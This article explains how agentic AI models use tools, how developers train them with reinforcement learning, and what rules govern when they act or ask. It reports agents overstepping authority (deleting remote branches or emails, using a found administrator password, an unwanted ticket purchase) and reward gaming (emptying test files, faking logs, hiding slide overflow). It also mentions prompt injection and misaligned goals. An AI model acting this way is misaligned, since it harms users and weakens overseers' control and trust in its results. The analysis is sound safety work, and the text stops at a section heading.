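# Agentic-by-default AI models: tool use, autonomy and safety

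## What it means for a model to act by default

A model is *agentic by default* when it plans, calls tools and pursues multi-step tasks unless someone tells it otherwise. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result, and continues until it ends the loop. A chatbot built on the same model answers and waits for the next message. An agent can search the web, edit files, run programs and send messages, sometimes for hours, from a single request. Developers used to build agents by wrapping a model in hand-written control code. Since about 2025 they have increasingly trained planning and tool use into the model itself, and in 2026 some also changed their products so that the model goes ahead unless something stops it.

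The change raises practical questions: how often such models do things nobody authorised, how much access they should have, and whether the people nominally in charge can still oversee them. None of these has a clear answer as long as "autonomous" can mean what a model is able to do, what it tends to do, what the software lets it do, or what its user agreed to.

### The model, the harness and the loop

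A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, a lecture for a course on training language models, Lambert gives two examples of requests that a model can't fulfill with its weights alone. If asked who is president today, the model can only answer from training data that ends at some past date. A request to move the research papers in a downloads folder and rename them by date is harder still, because it requires acting on a computer and the model can only produce tokens.

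A model uses tool calls to request actions. The developer lists the available tools in the text the model receives, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes, and the model writes a request in the same format. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a request to read a file consists of the tool's name (`shell`), the command (`cat README.md`) and the folder to run it in. The model only writes the request, and other software has to parse it, run the command and put the output where the model can read it.

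That software is the harness. Lambert includes in it the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool definitions, the loop, the handling of long histories, and the permissions and sandboxing that limit what the agent may touch. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as agentic LLM = LLM + harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes the harness from the environment where the task takes place, such as a code repository or a mailbox.

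*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the parts of OpenAI's Codex work together. The harness assembles a prompt from the instructions, the tool list, a note on the working environment and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call. The harness executes any tool call, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. When the prompt approaches the model's length limit, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, so an instruction from early in a session presumably remains only to the extent that the condensed version preserves it.

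The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of a tool call. The message often reports finished work, but Bolin notes that it can also be a question. The model can therefore ask the user a question on any pass instead of calling a tool.

### A short trajectory: "clean up old branches"

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, includes an example adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches." In the version-control system git, a branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Programmers have local branches on their own machines and remote branches on a shared server, so deleting a remote branch can affect their colleagues.

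Anthropic reports three actions: the agent listed remote branches, constructed a pattern match and issued a delete. Placed in the loop, with the opening and closing steps filled in from the way such loops work, the run looks like this:

1. The harness sends the model its standing instructions, the list of tools and the user's four words.
2. The model emits a tool call that lists the branches on the server. The harness runs it and appends the names to the prompt. So far the agent has only read.
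3. The model settles on a pattern that picks out some of the names as old. The user never said what "old" meant, so the model supplies the criterion.
4. The model emits a second kind of tool call, a command to delete every remote branch that fits the pattern. If the settings let it through, the harness runs it.
5. The model reads the output, finds nothing left to do and writes a closing message. Control returns to the user.

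The full record of such a run, including its messages, tool calls and results, is called a *trajectory*. Anthropic says it wants to block the fourth step because the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. Each step follows reasonably from the one before, but after step 2 the model could have ended its turn by asking which branches the user meant.

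### Pipeline-based and model-native agents

In this trajectory the model chose the steps. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, leaves open whether an agent must do so: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) more strictly reserves the word for a model that directs its own process and tool use rather than following a fixed script.

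*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how agents are changing, turns that contrast into two formal definitions. Both use a policy, written π, which is a rule for choosing actions. The model's weights, θ, produce the policy π_θ, and π_θ(a|s) is the probability that the model takes action *a* in state *s*. For a language model, the state is its input text (the task, the history and the results so far), and an action is a stretch of text, a tool call or a click on a screen. The policy of the agent as a whole is π_agent.

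For a pipeline-based agent, Sang and colleagues write:

a = f_pipeline(π_θ)

Here f_pipeline is logic that people wrote outside the model. It calls the model's policy, constrains or reworks the output, and so determines the final action *a*. A pipeline-based branch cleaner might be a script that lists local branches, asks the model which names look abandoned, shows the answer to the user and deletes the branches the user selects. The model judges the names but cannot delete anything on the server, because the script has no code for doing so. Sang and colleagues also count prompts as pipelines when a template makes the model alternate between thinking, acting and observing, since the template then sets the procedure.

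For a model-native agent the definition is:

π_agent ≡ π_θ

The sign ≡ means "is identical to". The model maps the state directly to an action, and training adjusts θ, mainly through reinforcement learning (rewarded trial and error), so that π_θ(a|s) does well on a task-oriented objective. Sang and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3, which learned when and how to call tools while reasoning, and K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their clearest comparison is between two automated research products. Google's early Deep Research ran its searches through an engineered pipeline, whereas OpenAI built its version by further training o3 to plan the whole investigation.

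Sang and colleagues regard pipelines as rigid and brittle because a script fails in situations its author did not foresee. They also acknowledge that pipelines are somewhat interpretable, which matters a good deal for safety. A reviewer can read f_pipeline and establish that no path through it leads to a remote delete, but nobody can yet do the same with the model's parameters, θ.

The equation is an idealisation, because a model-native agent still has a harness that can block a call or cut a run short. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) divides the work this way: "The model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes." The equation is best read as a claim about what picks the next step. Even then, most products fall between the two definitions, since a system prompt that sets out a procedure is part of a pipeline on Sang and colleagues' own terms.

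### Where the default sits

Acting can be the default at three layers, and different people control them.

The deepest place to set a model's default behavior is in its weights. Training can make a model more likely to follow one tool call with another than to stop and report. Lambert describes the depth of tool calling in one recent model as "learned, not prompted". A tendency learned in training carries over to every product that uses the model, including products built by other companies.

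Instructions, the text that the harness places in the prompt, form the layer above the weights. Codex inserts a message before the user's first one that describes the sandbox and when the model should ask for permission to run a command. It labels this message as coming from the developer, a role whose messages have more influence on the model than the user's. A developer can rewrite these instructions in an afternoon without retraining the model.

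Product settings determine what the harness does with a model's tool call. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a Manual mode, which asks for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, and an auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Sessions used to start in Manual mode. New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode since 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In current versions, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

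For most tasks, OpenAI recommends the "Ask for approval" mode, in which Codex edits files in the current workspace and runs routine commands without asking, but asks before it uses the internet or goes beyond the workspace. Despite its name, this mode is less strict than Claude Code's Manual mode, but it is stricter than letting an automated reviewer decide.

The layers can conflict. A model with a strong trained tendency to keep working will still stop in Manual mode because the harness holds its tool calls, while a model trained to check in may keep asking questions when no setting requires it. Anthropic's auto mode changes two layers at once, removing routine prompts and encouraging Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. A user who switches modes may think only the permissions have changed, when the model's instructions have changed too.

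### Ability, inclination, permission and authorisation

Three conditions had to hold for the model to delete the branches. It needed the *ability*, which it had because it knew the git commands and had a tool to run them. It needed the *inclination*, which in Sang and colleagues' notation is a high enough π_θ(a|s) for the delete command in that state. It also needed *permission*, meaning that the software technically allowed the action. The server accepted the user's credentials, and the harness did not hold the call. The deletion did not require *authorisation*, which is what the user had agreed the agent may do, and the four-word request barely specified it.

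Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, stress that an agent that can delete the files in a workspace is not necessarily allowed to. In their opening example, a user named Emily asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns its list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Emily finds that the archived threads were low priority and the deleted emails were promotions, so she has lost nothing important.

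Zhang and colleagues argue that an overstep matters even when it causes no loss, because an agent's basic duty when delegated a task is to stay within the scope granted, and a breach damages trust and the user's sense of control. It can also leave the user answerable at work for something the agent chose to do. Overstepping is a practical problem too, since Emily had to check the deletions herself to learn that they were harmless, and an agent that deletes when asked to suggest will eventually delete something she needs.

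Keeping to authorisation is hard for an agent because most of its authority comes from ordinary sentences, which are ambiguous and depend on context. Conventional software instead uses access rules that specify whether an account may delete something. In Anthropic's auto mode, the user's prompt establishes what is authorised, and anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. That rule can't apply to every action, since the agent picks nearly every command itself. Anthropic lets file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review, and the rule matters mainly for consequential steps. In another case from the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. Anthropic would block this because the user may have meant a different job,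 and the one the agent picked could have belonged to someone else.

### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. It distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs unattended in the background all day. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback has high agency but little autonomy.

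Their scale has five levels, each named for the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request; may suggest actions | Plans and runs the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and work with the user | Can edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads planning and execution, and consults the user on preferences and direction | Can give feedback, pause the work and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
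| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets a blocker or a consequential action | Approves, refuses or supplies credentials |
| 5 | Observer | Plans, decides and works around obstacles alone | Can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues use the same computer-using model, tools and request at each level to show that the levels do not depend on capability. The request is to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. At level 1 the user does the research while the agent proposes search queries and summarises reports. At level 3 the agent does the research but asks the user which areas deserve a closer look. At level 4 it asks the user only for things like a login or a key to an analysis tool, and for confirmation of the report's format. At level 5 it delivers a finished report.

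Feng and colleagues conclude from this that autonomy is a design decision and need not rise with capability. This is plainly true of product settings but less certain for the weights, because training produces the tendency to ask or press on, and a product team may be unable to set it precisely. They acknowledge a related difficulty at level 4, where an agent has to recognise which actions are consequential before it can bring them to the user. In the branch example, an approver would have helped only if the model or the harness had flagged the deletion for approval.

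### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

- **Overeager behaviour.** The agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it happened to find.
- **Honest mistake.** The agent misjudges how far an action's effects will spread. It takes a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch for its own.
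- **Prompt injection.** Someone has planted instructions in a file, web page or tool output, and these turn the agent from the user's task to the attacker's.
- **Misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own.

Any of the four causes could produce the delete command in the branch example. The model might have identified the branches as shared and treated them as clutter, or mistaken them for branches nobody else used. A file in the repository might have contained a planted instruction to purge the server. The model might have had an aim of its own that involved destroying a colleague's work. In each case the harness would receive the same command, and Anthropic's immediate remedy is to block it.

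Prevention depends on the cause. Better information about who uses a branch would correct an honest mistake but do little about overeagerness, and screening what the agent reads helps against injection but not misalignment. The cause can also be difficult to identify from a trajectory. Anthropic attributes the deletion of remote branches to overeagerness, yet describes the instruction behind it as "misinterpreted", which sounds at least partly like a mistake. The answer depends on what the model took the user to mean, which a list of commands may not show.

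## How developers train models to plan and use tools

The first language-model agents followed a procedure given in a prompt, which did not change the model's weights. ReAct, a method posted in October 2022, had the model write some reasoning, then an action such as a search, then more reasoning once the result came back. Reasoning and acting had been separate lines of research until then, according to Lambert, and modern agents still interleave the two in one stream of text.

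Function calling was one of the first tool-use skills that developers trained into models. Before GPT-4 supported it natively, application developers listed the available functions in a long prompt and wrote separate code to check whether the reply contained a call, as Andrew Ng recalls in *From Optimizing for People to Optimizing for Machines*. Native support made the calls much more reliable. Ng describes a path that many abilities have followed since: developers prompt a model for a behaviour, a few with valuable applications fine-tune a model for it, and the large providers train it into their models once enough people want it.

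Toolformer, a 2023 system, showed that a model could produce its own training data for tool use. The model inserted candidate tool calls into ordinary text, software ran them, and the researchers kept only the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict. They then fine-tuned the model on the text containing those calls. Later developers applied the same approach to whole tasks instead of single calls, generating many attempts and training on the ones that worked.

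### Continued pre-training and imitation

Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, but that text contains few examples of the steps an agent needs to learn. People usually publish a finished report or program and rarely include the searches and failed commands that led to it. Sang and colleagues call this a shortage of procedural data. Some makers of coding models therefore continue pre-training on software-engineering records and synthetic agent trajectories before fine-tuning. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the data now includes many sequences of a command, its output and the next command.

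The length of text a model can process also matters at this stage, because a long run of tool calls and their outputs would not fit in a window of a few thousand tokens. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot pre-trained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens in passages of 4,096 tokens. Near the end, it switched to passages of 32,000 tokens for another 60 billion tokens, then used an extension technique to lengthen the window to 128,000.

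Developers next use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce good trajectories token by token. They leave tool outputs out of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so that the model learns to write commands rather than guess their results. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) says that the Chinese company Meituan keeps only trajectories that reach the right final state, and also excludes failed calls and badly formatted turns within them from the loss. Those turns stay in the context, so the model sees the mistakes but learns only from the recovery.

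Sang and colleagues judge that paying people to write training trajectories is prohibitively expensive and often infeasible, since a single research report can involve many rounds of searching before drafting begins. Most developers who publish their methods have models write the trajectories instead.

### Kimi K2: synthetic tools, tasks and users

Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 and described its data pipeline in unusual detail. It first collected more than 3,000 real tools from the code-sharing site GitHub, all built to the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside systems. It then generated more than 20,000 synthetic tools by dividing broad categories, such as financial trading and robot control, into specific applications and writing tools for each. At this point, a synthetic tool is only a specification, consisting of a name, a description, an interface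 and an account of what the tool does.

Moonshot next created thousands of agents by pairing different system prompts with different sets of tools. It generated tasks for each agent, from simple to complex, and attached a rubric to every task. Each rubric lists the success criteria, the expected patterns of tool use and the points at which to check progress.

The agents then attempted the tasks in an environment simulated mostly by other models. One model played a user with a persona and speaking style over several turns of conversation. Another simulated the tools and tracked state, so that a booking made in one step still existed in the next. It also randomly varied the results to include partial failures and edge cases. A third model judged each trajectory against the rubric, and Moonshot kept only those that met the success criteria. The process produced tens of thousands of training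 examples.

Simulated tools are cheap but can behave differently from real software, as the K2 report acknowledges. For coding, Moonshot therefore added real sandboxes that executed the agent's code and ran test suites on it.

The simulated user in this design can answer questions, so a trajectory in which the agent asks before acting can still succeed and pass the filter. How often that happened depended on the personas and rubrics.

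After training K2 to imitate examples, Moonshot used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts. K2's solutions to mathematics problems could be checked against known answers. For software engineering, Moonshot built environments from GitHub issues and proposed code changes, each with tests that pass or fail, and ran more than 10,000 sandboxes at once. It left out problems that were too easy or too hard, because a model learns little from either. For tasks that no program can check, such as creative writing, K2 acted as its own critic by comparing pairs of its responses against a set of rubrics. Moonshot kept updating this critic with results from the checkable tasks.

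Results in the K2 report suggest that agent training helps a model make use of tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that was a standard test in 2025, K2 solved 51.8% when it had to write a single patch without running tests, and 65.8% when it worked in an agent loop with a command line and an editor. Between the same two settings, DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, rose only from 36.6% to 38.8%, and Alibaba's Qwen3 fell from 39.4% to 34.4%. The three models differ in much besides agent training, though, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

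### Why developers moved beyond imitation

Imitation ties a model to the examples it was trained on. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher*, an account of a research agent, fine-tuning data depends on specific versions of tools, and a model trained on it generalises poorly when those tools change. In reinforcement learning, the model explores many strategies for the same query and gets a reward for a correct solution, so it can find strategies that nobody demonstrated. Sang and colleagues credit DeepSeek's R1 with showing that rewards for the outcome alone were enough to train reasoning and planning, without step-by-step supervision.

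The best-known account of this kind of training at a closed developer comes from OpenAI. When it released o3 and the smaller o4-mini in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had used reinforcement learning to train both models to use tools and "to reason about when to use them." In its example, a user asks how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's. The model searches for utility data, writes Python code for a forecast, draws a graph and explains the main factors. If a search returns too little, it tries another. OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* adds that the models call tools within their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering.

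Function calling had taught models to produce a valid request. OpenAI describes also training models to decide when to use tools. Training adjusts a model's decisions to act, and to keep acting after a disappointing result, according to whether they led to a good answer. OpenAI calls the result an "ability to deploy tools based on desired outcomes" and presents it as a step towards a ChatGPT that carries out tasks independently.

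Moonshot later published results from training Kimi K3, K2's successor from July 2026. Lambert reports that in eight kinds of agent task, both test scores and the average number of steps the model took rose with the amount of reinforcement learning. The number of steps presumably rose because longer attempts succeeded more often.

### Environments in 2026

Reinforcement learning for mathematics requires questions and an answer checker. For agents, developers also have to build environments with file systems, services, data and tests, which Lambert regards as the bottleneck. These environments break for mundane reasons, such as an expired access key or a task that refers to a missing file. Developers can also easily make them trivial or impossible to solve.

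Recent reports describe several ways of producing training environments in bulk. *SynthTools* (2025), from Columbia University and the company Oumi, generates simulated environments by field and filters out tools that a model cannot imitate reliably. Training Qwen3 models on the resulting trajectories improved their scores on several tests, including some with real services. This is modest evidence that practice on simulated tools carries over to real ones. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a report on a model small enough to run on a laptop, describes a mixture of live online services, local Python tools and tools simulated by another model. For the Python tools, an agent with web access gathers real data and stores it in a local database, so that queries return plausible results.

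TMax, an open project that Lambert describes, assembled about 14,600 command-line environments from interchangeable parts. Its tasks range from a single command to workflows of 30 to 60 steps, and the reward depends only on the outcome. A standard run used eight machines with Nvidia H100 processors for two to three days, and one run for a nine-billion-parameter model cost about $3,150 in sandbox fees. Many runs collapsed after 300 training steps until the team fixed a numerical mismatch between the software that generated attempts and the software that trained the model on them.

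Moonshot trained K3 partly in mock versions of Gmail, Notion and Slack, where one attempt could run to thousands of tool calls. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, in the engineering newsletter codepointer, Moonshot used virtual machines because aggressive agents had crashed and deadlocked the lighter containers common in such work. A virtual machine can be idle 98% of the time while the model produces its next step, so Moonshot built a system that pauses the machine in about a tenth of a second and resumes it when needed.

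The published counts look comparable but measure different things:

| Work | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, July 2025 | Real tools; synthetic tools | 3,000+; 20,000+ |
| *SynthTools*, November 2025 | Simulated environments; tasks with a checkable result | 6,800; 79,925 |
| *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report*, January 2026 | Domains of tool use | 33 |
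| TMax, described by Lambert, June 2026 | Command-line environments | About 14,600 |
| Kimi K3, described by codepointer, July 2026 | Sandboxes created; disk images behind them | 51,219,741; 1,505,678 |

K3's 51 million sandboxes are individual running copies created during training and evaluation. The number of distinct starting points is closer to the 1.5 million disk images, though these may differ only slightly from one another.

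When Nvidia mixed many kinds of task in training its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, it found that each domain contributed too few samples to a training batch for the model to learn much from that domain. Developers often address this problem by training a specialist model for each domain and then merging the specialists. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes five specialists: software engineering, web development, the command line, web search and general use. Moonshot trained nine for K3, one for each combination of three domains and three levels of reasoning effort.

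The merging step works by distillation. The final model makes its own attempts and receives a reward for each token, based on the probability the relevant specialist assigns to that token compared with the probability the final model assigns. Nvidia reports that Nemotron's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, was 34.5% after imitation, 44.5% after reinforcement learning on mixed domains and 54.0% after distillation. On a simulated telephone-company help desk, its scores after the same stages were 55.7%, 82.7% and 92.9%.

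### The arithmetic of an outcome reward

An outcome reward is a score based only on whether an attempt completed the task. Many developers turn these scores into training signals with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant. Older methods trained a second large network to estimate how well an attempt was going. GRPO does not need one because it compares several attempts at the same task.

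If attempt *i* earns reward r_i, its group-relative advantage is:

A_i = (r_i − mean r) / std r

Here mean r and std r are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of an attempt's tokens when the attempt's advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative.

Suppose a model attempts one task eight times and succeeds twice, earning 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success therefore gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

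Suppose the task was to make a program's failing tests pass, and the tests need data from a database. One successful attempt repaired the connection using the account that the task supplied. The other used an administrator's password that it found in an old configuration file and that nobody had given it. The checker runs the tests, which pass in both cases, so both attempts receive +1.73. Because that number applies to the whole trajectory, training makes every action in the second attempt more probable, including the call that used the password.

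Suppose also that in one of the six failed attempts, the model found the same password and stopped to ask whether it could use it. If nobody is there to answer, the tests still fail and the attempt gets −0.58, the same as an attempt in which the model wrote broken code.

Rare successes get more credit. If the attempt with the password had been the only success of the eight, its advantage would have been about +2.65. Training therefore reinforces an unauthorised shortcut most strongly on tasks so hard that the legitimate route almost never works. If all eight attempts fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal, which is one reason for Moonshot to drop problems at either extreme.

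K2's own algorithm differs a little. It subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the two successes would count +0.75 each and the failures −0.25. For *K* attempts y_1 to y_K at a problem *x*, Moonshot minimises the average of:

(r_i − mean r − τ log [π_θ(y_i|x) / π_old(y_i|x)])²

π_old is the model that made the attempts, π_θ is the model in training, and τ is a positive constant. The squared term reaches zero when the logarithm equals (r_i − mean r) / τ. An attempt that scored above the average should thus become more probable than before, by an amount that τ limits. The formula has no more information than GRPO about how an attempt earned its reward, and the password still costs nothing.

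The arithmetic shows that the pressure exists, but not how strong it is. A model may seldom try the password, later training may push the other way, and measuring the side effects takes controlled experiments. However, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's announcement of the model, lists one such effect, "excessive proactiveness", among the model's limitations. When K3 meets a minor problem or an ambiguous request, it may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. Moonshot attributes this to training that emphasised long and difficult tasks. It offers no experiment to support the attribution, but it knows what the training contained, and a developer has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product. It advises customers who need firm boundaries to write explicit constraints into the system prompt or the project's instruction file, which would restrain the tendency without changing the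 weights that produce it.

### Penalties and graders

Developers know that models exploit the scoring used in training, and their reports describe many countermeasures. Some of TMax's attempts replaced the test files with empty ones, and others faked a program by printing simulated logs. GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, had to produce slides of a given shape during training and learned to hide the overflow when a slide was too long. Zhipu fixed the software that renders the slides and did not change the reward. Nvidia deletes the later history of a code repository and blocks access to GitHub so that an agent can't look up the original programmers' fix.

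K3's training adds graders that check for cheating. When the task is to speed up code for graphics processors, they penalize known tricks, such as storing the answers to earlier inputs or quietly lowering the numerical precision. A web project gets no reward if it fails to build or if the agent faked the result. Moonshot also pairs a visible test with a hidden one, and it can grade work in a copy of the finished sandbox so that the original stays unchanged.

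Other penalties concern length. K2 lost reward when a response exceeded a token budget set for its type of task, and K3 receives −1 for the same fault. Moonshot says the aim is to stop models from writing at needless length. A budget could also improve or worsen a model's conduct, since it discourages pointless steps but leaves fewer tokens for a clarifying question or a second check.

K2's training also included two honesty checks. One was for responses in which K2 claimed to have followed an instruction when it hadn't. The other used a separate judge model to find factual statements that the context didn't support.

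Almost all these measures are meant to keep false successes from raising the score. The password attempt would pass them because the model really did repair the program, left the tests alone and reported the result truthfully. Catching it requires a grader that has information about what the user had agreed to. If such a grader subtracted 2 from the attempt's reward, the group would contain one reward of 1, one of −1 and six of 0. The mean would be 0 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the legitimate success would get +2, the password attempt −2 and the six honest failures 0.

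K2's rubrics could in principle penalize an agent for exceeding its authority, since they specify expected patterns of tool use as well as success. KAT-Coder-V2's developers name "intent alignment" as one of three directions in which they scaled reinforcement learning, which may also be relevant. Neither necessarily includes such a penalty. Someone has to specify what the agent is not allowed to do in each task, which is harder to automate than a pass-or-fail test.

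When OpenAI tested o3 with web access, the model sometimes found the exact answer to a benchmark question online. OpenAI blocked some sites, had another model read every token of each attempt, and counted suspicious attempts as wrong even when the answer was right. In its announcement, OpenAI described these steps as a safeguard for the evaluation and didn't mention whether a similar monitor graded the model's attempts during training.

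### Models fitted to one harness

Training in a harness can also teach a model that harness's peculiarities. In July 2026, Willison (2026) reported in *Better Models* an observation by the programmer Armin Ronacher, who was working on a coding harness called Pi. Pi's editing tool accepts a fixed set of fields. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields, and Pi then rejected the call and prompted the model to retry. The edit itself was usually correct. Older Claude models, though generally weaker, had not made this mistake.

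Ronacher theorizes that Anthropic trained its recent models on the editing tools built into Claude Code. Claude Code's tool searches for a passage and replaces it. OpenAI's Codex uses a different mechanism, which OpenAI has said it trains its models to use well. The theory fits the pattern, but it is still a guess based on one harness and two models, and Anthropic has not described how it trained the models.

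Polar, an Nvidia project that Lambert cites, provides better evidence that harness training matters. It trained the same model with the same algorithm on the same tasks, and changed only the harness. In Codex, training raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 3.8% to 26.4%. In Qwen Code, a harness the model already handled well, the score went from 34.6% to 35.2%. Since the model scored so much higher in Qwen Code than in Codex before training, most of what reinforcement learning added in Codex was probably familiarity with Codex.

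Some developers now deliberately vary the harness during training. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on each type of task in at least two harnesses, and Moonshot trained K3 in configurations that reproduced its own Kimi Code as well as Claude Code, Codex and two others. Moonshot warns that a model trained in a single fixed harness can overfit, learning the particulars of that harness instead of the general skill. Even after this varied training, Moonshot says, K3 can become highly unstable if a harness doesn't return all of the model's earlier reasoning to it, or if a user switches to K3 partway through another model's session.

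Claims about how a model behaves may not hold when it runs in different software. A developer that tests its model only in its own harness has tested it with the software that suits it best. A customer who connects the same weights to other software may get more failed tool calls and more improvised repairs.

### What the reports leave out

Developers of open-weight models disclose far more about their training infrastructure than about what they reward. Lambert counts about seven pages on environments and sandboxes in the K3 report, but one sentence on the reinforcement-learning algorithm, which refers the reader to an earlier model. The K2 report describes its types of tool-use rubrics, but not how often the judge rejected trajectories or whether an agent lost marks for doing something the simulated user had not requested. The safety training it describes starts with prompts about risks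 such as violence, fraud and discrimination, and simulates attempts to talk the model into harmful answers. This training addresses what K2 should refuse to help with, not how far it should go when helping.

Closed developers disclose much less. OpenAI's announcement of o3 says that the company used reinforcement learning and increased both training compute and reasoning at the time of use by a further order of magnitude. It does not list the environments, give the number of tasks or describe the reward. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini is similarly brief on the subject, referring to "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought". TechTalks' *What to know about o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI’s new reasoning models* (2025) noted the lack of detail about architecture and training data.

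Outsiders can't tell whether an attempt in o3's training counted as a failure if the model stopped to ask a question, whether any grader checked permissions, or how often the model took a route its designers would have forbidden. The published pipelines make it reasonable to assume that closed developers also train on outcomes in many environments, but are a poor guide to the penalties, because each developer chooses its own and can change them from model to model.

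## The written rules on when a model should act and when it should ask

Developers disclose little about how training scores a model that stops to ask a question, but several publish instructions on when it should. These appear in system prompts, constitutions or model specifications, and developer guides. Constitutions and model specifications describe the conduct that a developer trains its models towards, while developer guides offer wording that customers can add to their own prompts. These texts show what a company intends, but only tests can show whether its models comply, because training may fail to instil a rule and a model may ignore an instruction in its prompt.

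### OpenAI's advice in 2023

OpenAI set out its early thinking in 2023, when GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have prevented this by making the model more reliable, the company running the agent by requiring approval for its actions, and the user by not letting it make purchases.

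Shavit and colleagues suggested giving agents common-sense assumptions about preferences a user hasn't stated, such as that people would rather not spend money. Without better information, an agent should lean towards the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal. It should ask when it is unsure what the user wants, especially if the answer could change what it does. They saw well-timed questions as a benefit of agents, since answering one can be easier than configuring a complicated app. But an agent that asks too often is hard to use, and its questions can intrude on privacy.

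For high-stakes steps, such as a large irreversible payment, they recommended that the user approve the action in advance. They warned that the user may lack the context to judge the action, and that someone who has to approve many actions will give each one little thought. For less serious actions that were easier to undo, the company could keep a log for the user to read afterwards. An agent could also stop after a set period until a person renewed its authority.

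Shavit and colleagues left open which actions need approval and how to balance good defaults that conflict. For example, avoiding disruption and avoiding needless questions often conflict when a request is ambiguous.

### Claude Opus 4.7: try first, then ask

Anthropic chose to have the model ask fewer questions when it released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) compares the prompts for Anthropic's chat apps and identifies a new section labelled `acting_vs_clarifying`. The full text is in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), an Indonesian-language page that gives the prompt in English.

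When a request leaves out minor details, the prompt directs Claude to make a reasonable attempt straight away. Claude should ask first only if it can't answer at all without the missing information, such as when the user mentions an attachment that isn't there. If it could resolve the ambiguity with a tool, such as by searching or checking the user's calendar, it should try that before asking. Once it has started, it should continue until it has a complete answer, searching again if the first results weren't relevant.

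Another section of the prompt extends this preference to actions outside the chat. If a user asks Claude to post an update to a team wiki or add an item to the to-do app Todoist, Claude should look for a connected service that can do this. A draft in the reply does not complete the task, so Claude should offer one only if there is no such service.

Most of the tools in the first section only read information, so a wrong guess leads to little worse than an unhelpful answer. Posting and sending have larger consequences, because other people may see the result before the user can correct it. A user who asks for a post has authorised one, though perhaps not its exact wording or audience. Neither section makes an exception for actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic doesn't define a "minor" detail, so the model has to decide whether a missing fact is minor.

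### What later Claude prompts keep

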